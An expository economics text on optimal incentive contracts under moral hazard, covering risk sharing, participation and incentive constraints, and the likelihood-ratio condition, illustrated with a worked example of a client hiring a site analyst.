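# Optimal Incentive Contracts When Outcomes Cannot Be Observed

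## The parties, the fee and the premises of the standard model

Principal–agent theory is the branch of economics that studies how to pay someone for work the payer cannot fully check. The *principal* delegates the task and the *agent* carries it out. Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), found elements of agency in essentially every contract, from employment to the relation between a state and its people. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, adds the examples of a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive answering to a board. The roles depend on the task, not on rank. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, treats the landlord as the principal when the issue is how well the tenant cares for the building, and the tenant as the principal when the issue is how well the landlord does.

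Suppose a client wants to open a second shop and hires an analyst to choose the site. The analyst can spend weeks counting passers-by, talking to neighbouring traders and reading leases. Or he can spend two afternoons with a map and write a report that looks much the same. The client can't sit beside him for weeks, and if she could, she might as well do the job herself. But a year later she can see whether the shop makes money.

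The analyst's *action* is the care he takes. Economists usually call it effort, but Holmström warns against taking the word literally. It can stand for any choice that matters to the principal and is a burden to the agent. *Chance* covers what neither party controls, such as roadworks or a rival opening across the street. Action and chance together produce the *outcome*, the result that the client values, so a site can fail despite the analyst's care or succeed without it. The *fee schedule* sets what the client pays for each outcome. It might be a flat sum, a share of the profit, or a bonus if the shop survives its first year.

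The client would rather pay for the analyst's care itself. Ross notes that the theory would lose most of its interest if the fee could depend directly on the act, because the client could then write a contract that forces the act she wants. Instead, she has to base the fee on the outcome, which depends on both the act and chance. If a shop fails, she cannot tell whether the analyst was lazy or unlucky. Spence and Zeckhauser (1971), in *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, model an insurer and a policyholder and find that an insurer who could observe chance directly would do just as well as one who could observe the policyholder's action.

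### Risk and the two constraints

Because the outcome depends partly on luck, a fee based on it is a gamble for the analyst. Economists describe his attitude to gambles with a utility function, which assigns a number to each sum of money. They assume that he ranks gambles by *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities.

If the analyst's utility is the square root of his pay, a coin toss between 36 and 196 gives him a utility of 6 or 14, for an average of 10. A certain 100 also gives him 10, so he is indifferent between the two, even though the coin toss pays 116 on average. The extra 16 is the *risk premium*, the additional expected pay he needs before he will accept uncertain pay. Someone who needs a positive premium is *risk averse*, and someone who cares only about average pay is *risk neutral*. The square root makes the analyst risk averse because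 each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Starting from 100, a fall of 64 lowers his utility by 4, but it takes a rise of 96 to increase it by 4.

The principal in the standard model is usually risk neutral, so she could bear the risk without compensation. If she shifts it to the analyst, she has to pay him for bearing it.

Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, write the agent's utility as u(w) − v(e), where w is his pay, e is his effort, u is his utility from money and v is his disutility of effort. Separating the two terms is a simplification, which implies that how hard he works doesn't change his attitude to gambles over money.

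One of the two constraints on the client is the *participation constraint*, which requires the contract to give the analyst at least what he would get by refusing it. Anything he receives above that minimum is a *rent*. Because he can refuse, the client must pay him a higher fee for any extra risk or effort she imposes on him. Holmström concludes that the two parties share an interest in finding the best contract, but adds that this holds in the model and not necessarily in practice.

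The *incentive constraint* requires the action that the client wants to be the analyst's best choice under the contract. A flat fee violates this constraint whenever the client wants effort that the analyst would rather avoid, because the analyst is paid the same either way.

Write x for the outcome, w(x) for the fee schedule, Ū for the utility of refusing and E[· | e] for an average taken on the assumption that the agent chooses effort e. The client then picks a fee schedule, and the effort she hopes to get from it, so as to

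maximise E[x − w(x) | e]

subject to

E[u(w(x)) | e] − v(e) ≥ Ū (participation), and

E[u(w(x)) | e] − v(e) ≥ E[u(w(x)) | e′] − v(e′) for every other effort e′ (incentive).

The order of moves affects the result. The client makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a fee schedule, and the analyst accepts or refuses. If he accepts, he chooses his effort without knowing how chance will affect the outcome. Both of them then see the outcome, and the client pays what the schedule prescribes. Before she offers a schedule, she works out what he would do under each one. Spence and Zeckhauser treated separately the cases in which the individual learns the result of chance before he acts, such as a patient who already knows how ill he is when he decides how much to spend on treatment.

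### What the principal cannot see and what nobody can prove

*Moral hazard* is the conflict that arises when the agent's action is hidden and he and the principal prefer different actions. The phrase seems to come from nineteenth-century fire insurers, who, according to Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, distinguished physical hazards such as lightning from the hazard of a careless policyholder. Economists also call the problem hidden action.

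Hidden information is a different problem, in which the agent knows a fact that the principal doesn't, such as how good he is at this work. If he knows it before signing, the client has to worry about which analysts her offer attracts, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. He may also learn something after signing, such as that the high street is about to close for a year, and keep it to himself. Rasmusen credits the distinction between hidden actions and hidden knowledge to the economist Kenneth Arrow, and classes the standard model as one of hidden action, in which the parties start out equally informed and the agent knows more than the principal only once he has acted.

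This is a large simplification, as Ross recognized. People often hire an agent because he knows more than they do. Ross set that reason aside to make the problem tractable, but conceded that anyone who does so still has to show that the simplified problem keeps what is essential.

A fact is *observable* if a party can see it, and *verifiable* if that party can also prove it to whoever enforces the contract. If the client runs into her analyst at the cinema three afternoons in a row, she has observed something about his effort, but she would struggle to prove to a judge that he had broken a promise to be diligent. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo define moral hazard by the unverifiability of effort, which means that a contract cannot be conditioned on effort because no court could know whether the agent had broken his word. In a single contract enforced by a court, unobservable effort and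 unverifiable effort have nearly the same consequences, since the fee can depend only on what the court can check, but the consequences of unobservability and unverifiability differ when the outcome itself is in doubt.

A *signal* is anything observed that gives information about what the agent did, such as the outcome or a log of the analyst's site visits.

### Where the model came from

Economists developed this set-up in about a decade. Wilson, in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), studied a group of people who must make one decision together under uncertainty and share the proceeds, though they differ in their beliefs and tolerance for risk. Because the decision is common to all of them, the problem was one of sharing. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, later corrected his main result. Spence and Zeckhauser introduced the hidden action.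 They studied an insurer who sees only the policyholder's outcome, and showed that the insurer must give up some risk-spreading to keep the policyholder careful. Ross stated the principal's problem in general form and asked when the need to motivate the agent causes no loss. Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, written in 1975, supplied much of the mathematics. According to Holmström, he was the first to treat in general terms how to get an agent to work diligently. Two papers of 1979 then gave the theory its familiar form. Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, described the fee schedule as both allocating risk and creating incentives. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when further evidence about the agent's action improves the contract.

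### Six premises

The standard model rests on the following premises. Some of these economists stated them openly and others left them in the notation.

1. **Both parties observe the outcome and can prove it.** Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, says so at the start: the outcome is observable and verifiable, which means that the parties can write an enforceable contract on it. The client and the analyst must agree on whether the shop made money, and so must a judge.

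2. **The principal knows which actions the agent could take and how each affects the outcome.** Ross's principal knows which act every possible fee schedule would lead to. Holmström has both parties hold the same beliefs about the probabilities, so that she can forecast the agent's behaviour without seeing it. An odd consequence follows. Under the best contract the client knows perfectly well how hard the analyst worked, and a failed shop tells her nothing new about him. She lets his fee fall all the same, because a schedule that forgave bad luck would have given him no reason to work.

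3. **Each party cares only about its own money and, in the agent's case, its own effort.** The analyst takes no pleasure in the client's success and feels no guilt at her loss. Economists call preferences *interdependent* when one party's satisfaction depends partly on how well the other does, and the standard model leaves them out.

4. **The principal knows the agent's attitude to risk.** She needs his utility function to work out what premium he will ask for and how strongly he will respond to a bonus.

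5. **Someone enforces the contract as written.** Rasmusen puts courts in the background, ready to punish any breach that public information can prove. Stole adds a stronger requirement, that the principal commit herself never to change the terms, even when a change would suit both sides. Once the analyst has done the work, and before the shop opens, both would gain by swapping his risky fee for a slightly smaller sure one. But if he sees that swap coming, he has no reason to do the work.

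6. **The agent can refuse, and the principal knows what refusing is worth to him.** Rasmusen observes that even a monopolist faces such a limit, since the agent can stay unemployed. Letting the principal make a take-it-or-leave-it offer is, on his view, mostly a convenience. One can set the value of refusing at whatever competing principals would force her to pay.

None of the six premises is exactly true of real contracts, but a model can be useful without being exactly true. This model's conclusions do depend a good deal on the first and third premises. The client has nothing to tie the fee to if the outcome can't be proved, and she may need to tie less of the fee to how her shop does if the analyst already cares about that.

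### The worked example

In this example, amounts are in thousands of dollars. A successful shop is worth 300 to the client and a failed one is worth 0. Her analyst chooses between high effort, the weeks of fieldwork, and low effort, the two afternoons with the map.

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability of failure | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average value to the client, before the fee | 240 | 120 |
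| Cost of effort to the analyst, in utility | 2 | 0 |

The client is risk neutral. The analyst's utility is the square root of his pay, minus 2 if he works hard. Refusing the job gives him a utility of 10, the same as a certain payment of 100 without hard work. The square root is undefined for negative pay, so the example also sets a minimum fee of zero. Economists call such a minimum *limited liability*.

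Success is evidence of high effort, and the *likelihood ratio* measures how strong that evidence is. It is the probability of an observation under one action divided by its probability under another. For high effort relative to low, the ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for success and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for failure.

If the client pays s after a success and f after a failure, and wants high effort, the participation constraint is

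0.8√s + 0.2√f − 2 ≥ 10

and the incentive constraint is

0.8√s + 0.2√f − 2 ≥ 0.4√s + 0.6√f.

Under a flat fee of 121, s and f are equal. The analyst's utility would be 11 − 2 = 9 with high effort, which is less than he gets by staying at home, and 11 with low effort. He therefore takes the job and chooses low effort, and the client pays 121 for a venture worth 120 to her on average.

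## Fee schedules that only share risk

Suppose the analyst enjoys fieldwork and doesn't mind doing weeks of it. He and the client can still disagree about where to open the shop. A unit in a new railway station might make a fortune or nothing, while one on a suburban parade would earn a steady income. Each person's preference depends on their attitude to risk and on how the fee divides the proceeds. Since the analyst doesn't mind the effort, the fee schedule only has to address risk, and economists had solved much of this problem before they turned to effort.

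### The efficient sharing rule

For the moment, let the client be risk averse too. Following Ross, write U for her utility and G for the analyst's. As before, x is the outcome and w the fee, so she keeps x − w. A fee schedule is *Pareto efficient* if no other schedule would make one party better off without making the other worse off. To find such schedules, one maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, E[U(x − w) + λG(w)], where λ is the weight on the analyst. Since the schedule can set a separate fee for each outcome, one can maximise the expression in brackets at each x, which gives

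U′(x − w) = λG′(w) for every outcome x.

The prime marks marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more money. The ratio of the client's marginal utility to the analyst's must therefore be the same whether the shop thrives or fails.

If the ratio varied, both could gain by trading. Suppose success and failure are equally likely. His marginal utility is 1 in either case, while hers is 1 after a success and 2 after a failure. If he accepts $1 less after a failure in return for $1.50 more after a success, she gains 2 after a failure and loses 1.5 after a success, while he loses 1 and gains 1.5, so both are better off on average. Such trades are impossible only when the ratio is constant.

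Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, derived this rule by studying insurance companies that trade risks with one another, and Wilson applied it to his syndicates. The rule does not determine λ. A larger λ means a more generous fee, and Borch thought the companies would have to negotiate over it. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) is one of several later attempts to choose among the efficient rules, and it also describes an earlier proposal to add a condition of long-run fairness. In the standard model the participation constraint determines λ, because the client makes the offer and pays no more than she must.

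How much of each gain or loss the analyst should bear depends on the two parties' *risk tolerance*. For the client this is −U′/U″, where U″ is the rate at which her marginal utility changes, and for the analyst it is −G′/G″. Someone with a risk tolerance of 100 would want about 0.5 to accept a coin toss that wins or loses 10. Someone with a tolerance of 200 would want about 0.25. Differentiating the efficiency condition gives the analyst's share of a small change in the outcome:

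w′(x) = (analyst's risk tolerance) / (analyst's risk tolerance + client's risk tolerance).

The simplest case is *constant absolute risk aversion*, in which a person's risk tolerance stays the same however rich he becomes. Give the client a tolerance of 200 and the analyst one of 100, in thousands of dollars as before. Their utilities are then U(y) = −e^(−y/200) and G(w) = −e^(−w/100). Putting these into the efficiency condition and taking logarithms gives

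w = x/3 + k,

where k is a constant that depends on λ. The analyst bears one third of every swing and the client two thirds, so a shop that earns 300 instead of 0 raises his fee by 100.

If refusing is worth a certain 100 to him and the shop succeeds with probability 0.8, k is about 29.5. He then receives 129.5 after a success and 29.5 after a failure, an average of 109.5. The client pays more on average than the flat 100 he would have accepted, but she is better off because he carries some of the risk. The venture is worth as much to her as a certain 111 under the sharing rule, compared with a certain 94 under the flat fee.

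A risk-neutral client gains nothing from sharing risk with the analyst. Her marginal utility is constant, so the efficiency condition requires the analyst's to be constant too, which means a flat fee. Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, explains that a risk-neutral party has infinite risk tolerance and so should carry all the risk. If we drop the analyst's cost of effort from the worked example, the risk-neutral client pays a flat 100 and keeps 140 on average. The analyst would find a fee of 121 after a success and 36 after a failure equally attractive, but it would cost her 104 on average.

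If the analyst is risk neutral and the client is risk averse, the analyst instead pays the client a fixed sum and keeps whatever the shop makes.

### When the agent chooses as the principal would

An efficient schedule divides the proceeds of a given site well, but the analyst also picks the site. Ross studied schedules that satisfy what he called *similarity*:

U[x − w] = aG[w] + b, with a greater than 0.

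Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change how it ranks gambles. If the fee schedule relates the analyst's utility to the client's in this way, they rank the sites in the same order. He therefore picks the site she would have picked, even if he cares only about his own fee.

The schedule w = x/3 + k passes this test. Under it, each party's utility is a constant multiple of −e^(−x/300), so both judge sites as a single owner with a risk tolerance of 300 would. That owner would value the shop in the example as much as a guaranteed 211, the sum of the analyst's 100 and the client's 111. Both parties would therefore want to switch to a site that was sure to earn 215, and neither would want to switch to one that was sure to earn 205.

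Ross found that any two of similarity, efficiency and linearity imply the third, where linearity means that the fee is a fixed sum plus a fixed share of the outcome. Most of the proof is short. Differentiating the similarity condition gives

U′ · (1 − w′) = aG′ · w′.

If the schedule is also efficient, we can replace U′ with λG′. G′ then cancels, leaving w′ = λ/(λ + a), which is constant, so the schedule is linear. If we instead assume similarity and linearity, w′ is constant, so U′/G′ must also be constant, and the schedule is efficient. The same algebra in reverse shows that efficiency and linearity imply similarity.

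A flat fee is an exception. It is efficient when the client is risk-neutral, and it is a linear fee in which the analyst's share is zero. But it leaves the analyst indifferent between sites, so he is willing to choose the one the client wants but has no incentive to do so.

Efficiency and linearity seldom go together. For the analyst's share to stay the same as the outcome rises, the two risk tolerances have to keep in step. Ross showed that this happens over a range of values of λ only if both parties have *linear risk tolerance* with a common slope c:

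−U′/U″ = cy + d and −G′/G″ = cw + e,

where y is the client's money, w the analyst's, and d and e are constants. Pratt (2000) lists what this allows. Both utilities must be exponential, or both logarithmic, or both the same power of money. Two people with square-root utility qualify, for instance, and should split the proceeds in fixed proportions. A client with exponential utility and an analyst with square-root utility don't.

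One exception is two partners with identical utility functions. Whatever the shape of those functions, an equal split is efficient, linear and similar. But if one partner bargains for slightly more than half, the efficient rule will usually be nonlinear. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, proved that outside the linear-tolerance class such exceptions occur at most at isolated values of λ.

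A mismatched pair can disagree even when the analyst doesn't mind the effort and they share the risk efficiently. Suppose the client's tolerance is still 200, but the analyst has logarithmic utility, so his tolerance equals his pay. He should then bear a fifth of the next dollar when his fee is 50 and half of it when his fee is 200. One efficient schedule for this pair follows.

| Outcome | Analyst's fee | Left for the client |
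|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 158 | 90 | 68 |
| 427 | 200 | 227 |

Suppose the suburban shop is certain to earn 158, while the station shop is equally likely to earn 427 or nothing. For the analyst, the uncertain fee from the station is worth as much as a guaranteed 100, which is more than the 90 he would get from the suburb. For the client, what remains after the fee is worth as much as a guaranteed 44, well below the 68 she would keep from the suburb. The analyst therefore picks the station, even though the client would have picked the suburb.

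The client could often restore agreement by solving the similarity condition for w and paying that, but outside the linear-tolerance class the resulting schedule will generally divide the risk badly. Insisting on a fixed share can also be inefficient. Jensen and Nielsen (2016), in *How suboptimal are linear sharing rules?*, studied two investors who must hold the same portfolio and split the proceeds linearly, and found significant losses when their attitudes to risk differed a lot. Pratt and Zeckhauser found that almost any group outside the class will sometimes agree to draw lots between two risky projects even though it would reject either one alone. This can happen because one project suits one member and the other suits another.

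All this assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities. If they don't, they have a reason to bet against each other through the fee. Amershi and Stoeckenius showed that linear contracts are sufficient but not necessary for a group whose members hold different beliefs to act as one decision-maker. Wilson had concluded that they were necessary.

### Tasks on which attitudes to risk don't matter

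Ross also looked for tasks on which the client's best schedule is efficient whatever the two utility functions are. The obvious case is a task with one action that beats all the others however chance turns out. If one site would earn more than any other in good times and bad, an analyst will choose it whatever their attitude to risk.

His second class contains every payoff of the form H[θB(a) − C(a)], where θ is the unknown state of the world, a is the action, and H, B and C can be any functions. It includes problems in which the agent has to guess θ and the payoff depends on how far off his guess is.

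Suppose the client needs a forecast of daily customers so that she can order stock. Every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and an overestimate costs her as much as an underestimate of the same size. The analyst should say 50. That guess has an 80 per cent chance of being within 40 of the truth, compared with 70 per cent for a guess of 30. For any margin of error, no other guess is more likely to fall within it. So any fee that rises with the client's payoff leads him to say 50, whether he is cautious or not.

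Ross thought that tasks in this class were "quite likely to arise in practice", and gave statistical estimation as an example. But his derivation relies on θ being uniformly distributed, as in the forecast above. Suppose instead that the shop will draw either 0 customers, with probability 0.6, or 100, with probability 0.4, and that the payoff is 100 minus the error. A risk-neutral person who kept the payoff would guess 0, while someone with square-root utility would hedge and guess about 31. The right guess therefore depends on who bears the risk. Ross acknowledged that plausible payoffs outside his class are easy to find, and that in general the need to motivate the agent does prevent efficient risk sharing.

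### An observed payoff and an agent who doesn't mind the work

A schedule such as w = x/3 + k works only if both parties can see and prove the outcome. If nobody could establish what the shop had earned, and there were no other evidence, the client could offer only a flat fee. For the client with a tolerance of 200, that would reduce the value of the venture from 111 to 94. A risk-neutral client would lose nothing, since she wanted a flat fee anyway, and an analyst who doesn't mind the work has no reason to pick a worse site. An unobservable outcome is therefore a fairly mild problem as long as effort is no burden to the analyst.

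The result depends far more on the assumption that the agent doesn't mind effort. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, point out that in the models of Wilson and Ross the agent's action affects him only through the payoff, so he and the principal can disagree only because they feel differently about risk. In most real agency relationships, they argue, the agent would also rather work less, other things equal, while the principal doesn't mind how hard he works. Similarity can't resolve that conflict, because it aligns only how the two parties rank divisions of the proceeds, and the analyst now also considers how much effort each choice would take him, which the client doesn't.

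Many jobs involve both conflicts, but the kind of alignment Ross studied may still be a good guide when choices matter most. Diamond (1995), in *Managerial Incentives*, considered managers who both exert effort and make choices. He found that the best pay schedule tends towards a proportional share of the payoff when the choices matter much more than the variation in the cost of inducing effort, provided that the manager has a rich enough set of choices.

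In the worked example, a flat fee of 100 is the best the risk-neutral client can offer if fieldwork doesn't reduce the analyst's utility. If high effort lowers his utility by 2 units, he still accepts the fee but spends two afternoons with the map instead of doing fieldwork, and the client's average gain falls from 140 to 20.

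## The optimal contract when effort is hidden

If the client wants the analyst to do more than spend two afternoons with the map, the fee has to depend on how well the shop does. The best contract exposes the analyst to only as much risk as is needed to get him to do the fieldwork.

### Solving the worked example

The algebra is easier if we work with the analyst's utility instead of his pay. Let S be his utility from the fee after a success and F his utility from the fee after a failure, so that s = S² and f = F². The incentive constraint becomes

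0.8S + 0.2F − 2 ≥ 0.4S + 0.6F, or S − F ≥ 5.

Fieldwork costs him 2 units of utility and raises the chance of success by 0.4, so a success has to be worth 2/0.4 = 5 units more to him than a failure. The participation constraint becomes

0.8S + 0.2F ≥ 12.

The client wants to meet both constraints as cheaply as possible. If the analyst's average were above 12, she could lower S and F by the same amount and leave the gap between them alone. The gap costs her money too. Because pay is the square of utility, average pay equals the square of average utility plus the variance of utility, which here is

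144 + 0.16(S − F)².

So she keeps the gap at 5 and the average at 12. That gives S = 13 and F = 8, or a fee of 169 after a success and 64 after a failure.

| | Fee after success | Fee after failure | Average fee | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort, which the client can see | 144 | 144 | 144 | 96 |
| High effort, hidden | 169 | 64 | 148 | 92 |
| Low effort, flat fee | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |

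Economists call the contract in the first row the *first best* and the one in the second row the *second best*. The difference of 4 is the risk premium, which compensates the analyst for bearing a risk that neither party wanted. It leaves him no better off, since his expected utility is 10 in every row.

A premium of 4 is small next to a gain of 92, but it grows with the square of the gap. If fieldwork lowered the analyst's utility by 4 units instead of 2, the gap would have to be 10 and the premium would be 16. Even a small premium can stop a marginal venture. If a success were worth 182, the client would gain 1.6 on average by hiring an analyst she could watch. If she couldn't watch him, the premium of 4 would turn that gain into an average loss of 2.4, so she would not open the shop.

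The fees of 169 and 64 do not depend on what a success is worth to the client, as long as she still wants high effort. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo point out that this is true whenever the principal is risk neutral. The value of the outcome affects which effort she wants, but the cheapest fee schedule for getting that effort depends only on the agent's preferences and on what can be inferred about his effort from the outcome.

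### The general condition

The same reasoning works with any number of outcomes. As in the discussion of risk sharing, let U be the client's utility and G the analyst's utility from money. Let p_H(x) and p_L(x) be the probabilities of outcome x under high and low effort. The standard method is to assign a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, λ for participation and μ for incentives, and then work out what happens if the client raises the fee for one outcome by a small amount.

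- She loses U′ with probability p_H(x).
- The analyst gains G′ with probability p_H(x), which the client values at λ because it relaxes the participation constraint.
- High effort becomes more attractive relative to low effort by (p_H(x) − p_L(x))G′, which she values at μ.

At the best schedule these effects cancel for every outcome. Dividing through by p_H(x)G′ gives

U′(x − w)/G′(w) = λ + μ[1 − p_L(x)/p_H(x)].

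If the analyst can vary his effort continuously, the relevant alternative is to work slightly less, and the condition becomes

U′(x − w)/G′(w) = λ + μ · p_e(x | e)/p(x | e),

where p_e is the rate at which the probability of x changes with effort. Economists often write this as V′(x − s)/u′(s) = λ + μ · f_a/f, with s for the fee, a for the action and f for the probability density of the outcome.

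The left-hand side is the ratio of marginal utilities that Borch's rule holds constant. If λ were the only term on the right, the condition would be Borch's rule, and a risk-neutral client would pay a flat fee. The other term is the departure from efficient risk sharing. Its size depends on μ, which measures how much the incentive constraint lowers the client's payoff. In his 1979 paper, Holmström proved that μ is positive whenever effort is productive and a burden to the agent, so even under the best contract the client would benefit if the analyst worked a little harder.

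The fraction after μ measures the evidence about effort. It is positive for outcomes that effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. Holmström also interpreted it as a ratio of benefit to cost. Changing the fee for an outcome greatly improves incentives if effort strongly affects how often that outcome occurs, and it greatly worsens risk sharing if the outcome occurs often.

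In the worked example U′ is 1 and 1/G′ is twice the analyst's utility from his fee, so the left-hand side is 26 after a success and 16 after a failure. The bracket is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 for success and 1 − 3 = −2 for failure. The condition then reads

26 = λ + 0.5μ and 16 = λ − 2μ,

which gives μ = 4 and λ = 24. If μ were zero, the fee would be a flat 144, which gives the analyst a utility of 12. Hidden effort moves him up by 1 unit after a success and down by 4 after a failure. The penalty is larger because a failure is the stronger evidence. Failure is three times as likely if he slacks, whereas success is only twice as likely if he works.

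In Holmström's example, a repairman's effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs and earns money before it breaks down. For one choice of numbers, the best fee for a machine that earns x is (x/2 + 1/4)², which rises more steeply as x increases. An early breakdown costs the repairman little, because machines often break down early even after careful work, while a very long run earns him a large bonus. With the weight on his welfare held fixed, he puts in half the effort he would if the owner could watch him.

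### Why a better outcome can earn a lower fee

The outcome's value to the client affects the right-hand side of the condition only through the information it provides about effort. If the client is risk-neutral, the fee rises with the likelihood ratio, so it rises with the outcome only if the likelihood ratio does.

In his Nobel lecture, Holmström describes a case in which it doesn't. Times are either good or bad, and effort makes a modest difference in each. To build such a case from the worked example, suppose the town is equally likely to have a slow year or a boom. In a slow year the shop earns 0 or 100, and in a boom it earns 200 or 300. The shop earns the higher figure for that year with probability 0.8 if the analyst works hard and 0.4 if he doesn't.

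| Shop earns | Probability, high effort | Probability, low effort | Likelihood ratio | Best fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 64 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 169 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 64 |
| 300 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 169 |

The client pays 169 for a shop that earns 100 but 64 for one that earns 200, because a shop earns 200 only in a boom, when a well-chosen shop would probably have earned 300.

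Few real contracts look like this, because the analyst could gain by destroying some of the takings. When the shop earned 200, he could throw away half and collect an extra 105. If he can do this, the client has to offer a fee that never falls as the outcome rises. The best such schedule in this example pays 16, 144, 144 and 196. It costs her 152 on average, so the risk premium doubles from 4 to 8.

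The other way to exclude the odd schedule is to assume that the likelihood ratio always rises with the outcome, which economists call the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. Many standard probability distributions satisfy it. It is stronger than assuming that effort makes good outcomes more likely. In the table, hard work never lowers the chance of reaching any given level of earnings, but the property still fails.

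### An agent who doesn't mind risk

If the analyst is risk neutral, the client can make him bear all the risk at no cost to her. Suppose he would still want 100 to take the job, and that fieldwork costs him 44 in money, so that his effort is as expensive as before. The client can sell him the venture for 96. He then expects 240 − 96 − 44 = 100 if he does the fieldwork and 120 − 96 = 24 if he doesn't. So he does the fieldwork and expects to earn what he could get elsewhere. The client gets 96 whatever happens, which is what she would earn if she could see his effort.

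The agent pays a fixed fee and keeps everything the project earns, so he weighs the full benefit of his effort against its cost. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to the economics prize for Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, calls this a franchise contract.

A sale requires the analyst to have enough money to pay 96 and bear the loss if the shop fails. A sale isn't necessary in this example, because a fee of 166 after a success and 56 after a failure would also average 144 and give him just enough reason to work. But that schedule depends on his having a good alternative job, which keeps the fee after a failure above zero.

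Now suppose refusing the job is worth nothing to him. The client would like to pay only the 44 that his effort costs. Since fieldwork raises the chance of success by 0.4, the fee must be at least 44/0.4 = 110 higher after a success than after a failure. An average of 44 with a gap of 110 would mean paying him 66 after a success and charging him 44 after a failure. Under limited liability she can't charge him, so the best she can do is pay 110 after a success and nothing after a failure. He receives 88 on average for work that costs him 44. The other 44 is a rent. He would take the job for less, but a lower fee would not get him to do the fieldwork.

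Unlike a risk premium, this rent makes the agent better off. But it is still a cost to the client, and she may give up useful effort to avoid it. If a success were worth 200, fieldwork would raise the parties' joint gain from 80 to 116. The client would keep only 72 of that after paying for fieldwork, compared with 80 if she paid nothing and accepted low effort, so she would choose low effort.

In the original example, the floor of zero makes no difference because the lower fee is 64. It would matter only if the analyst with square-root utility got a utility below 2 from refusing the contract.

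With many possible outcomes, limited liability also affects the shape of the schedule. Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, studied a risk-neutral agent who can't pay anything in, and required that a better outcome never leave either party worse off. They extended Robert Innes's 1990 result that the best contract is debt, where the principal takes everything up to a threshold and the agent keeps everything above it. They found that debt is best if the return to providing incentives is higher when luck is good. If the return is higher when luck is bad, the best contract is a bonus with a cap. A fixed share of the outcome is among the best contracts only if the return is the same at every level of luck.

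### Checking every alternative effort

With two levels of effort, there is one incentive constraint. If the analyst can choose any amount of fieldwork, there are infinitely many, one for each amount he might do instead. The *first-order approach* replaces them with one equation, which requires that a small change in effort leave his expected utility unchanged. This approach gives the continuous version of the general condition.

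The first-order approach can fail because the analyst's expected utility can be flat at a point that is not its highest. Suppose effort e runs from 0 to 1 and lowers the analyst's utility by 2e, and the chance of success is 0.4 + 0.4(3e² − 2e³). This curve is S-shaped, so the first few hours of fieldwork are almost useless, the next few days help a lot, and the last few add little. If the client sets the gap between the utilities of success and failure at 4, the analyst's expected utility is flat at e = 0.70. A client who relied on the first-order approach would expect that much effort, but the analyst would choose to do no extra fieldwork because he would be about 0.15 units better off.

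Mirrlees showed that the approach can give the wrong answer in this way. Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, proved that it gives the right answer when two conditions both hold. The first is the monotone likelihood ratio property, which ensures that the fee rises with the outcome. The second is that the probability of falling short of any given outcome declines with effort at a diminishing rate. Given a rising fee, this ensures that each further hour of effort benefits the analyst less than the one before, so his expected utility has a single peak.

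The second condition rules out the S-shaped curve, but it also rules out many cases that economists would like to keep. If the outcome is effort plus random noise, for example, the condition requires that larger values of the noise are never less likely than smaller ones, which isn't true of a bell curve. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo remark that it is hard to find distributions that satisfy both of Rogerson's conditions.

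Ian Jewitt offered an alternative in 1988. Kirkegaard (2012), in *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems*, explains how the two results are related. Jewitt needs a schedule under which the agent's utility rises with the outcome at a diminishing rate, while Rogerson needs only that it rises, but Jewitt's stronger requirement lets him put a weaker condition on the probabilities. Kirkegaard also shows that neither condition on the probabilities can be relaxed further without assuming more about the schedule.

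In 1983, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart avoided the shortcut with a two-step method. For each possible action, the client finds the cheapest schedule that would make the agent choose it. She then compares the actions, net of what each would cost her, and picks the best. The solution of the worked example followed these steps, with high effort costing her 148 and low effort 100. Choosing utilities instead of fees makes the first step manageable because the constraints become linear. The problem is simpler still if the agent is risk neutral and has limited liability. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, present this case as a set of linear programs, one for each action, which a computer can solve quickly.

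The first step sometimes shows that no schedule will work. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz proved in 1991 that the principal can't induce an action if some random mixture of the agent's other actions would produce each outcome equally often with less disutility to him on average. On the S-shaped curve this excludes every effort strictly between 0 and 0.75, because the analyst could match its success rate with less disutility by randomizing between 0 and 0.75. Kirkegaard found that in some models, including those with two outcomes and continuous effort, the first-order approach becomes valid again once the client considers only the efforts she can induce. His modified approach handles the counterexample that Mirrlees used against the original.

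### Penalties so rare that no contract is best

In some cases the client can do as well as if she could see the analyst's effort. Suppose a shop chosen with care always earns at least 100, while a careless choice sometimes earns less. She can pay a flat fee and threaten a severe penalty if the shop earns less than 100. The analyst works, never pays the penalty and bears no risk.

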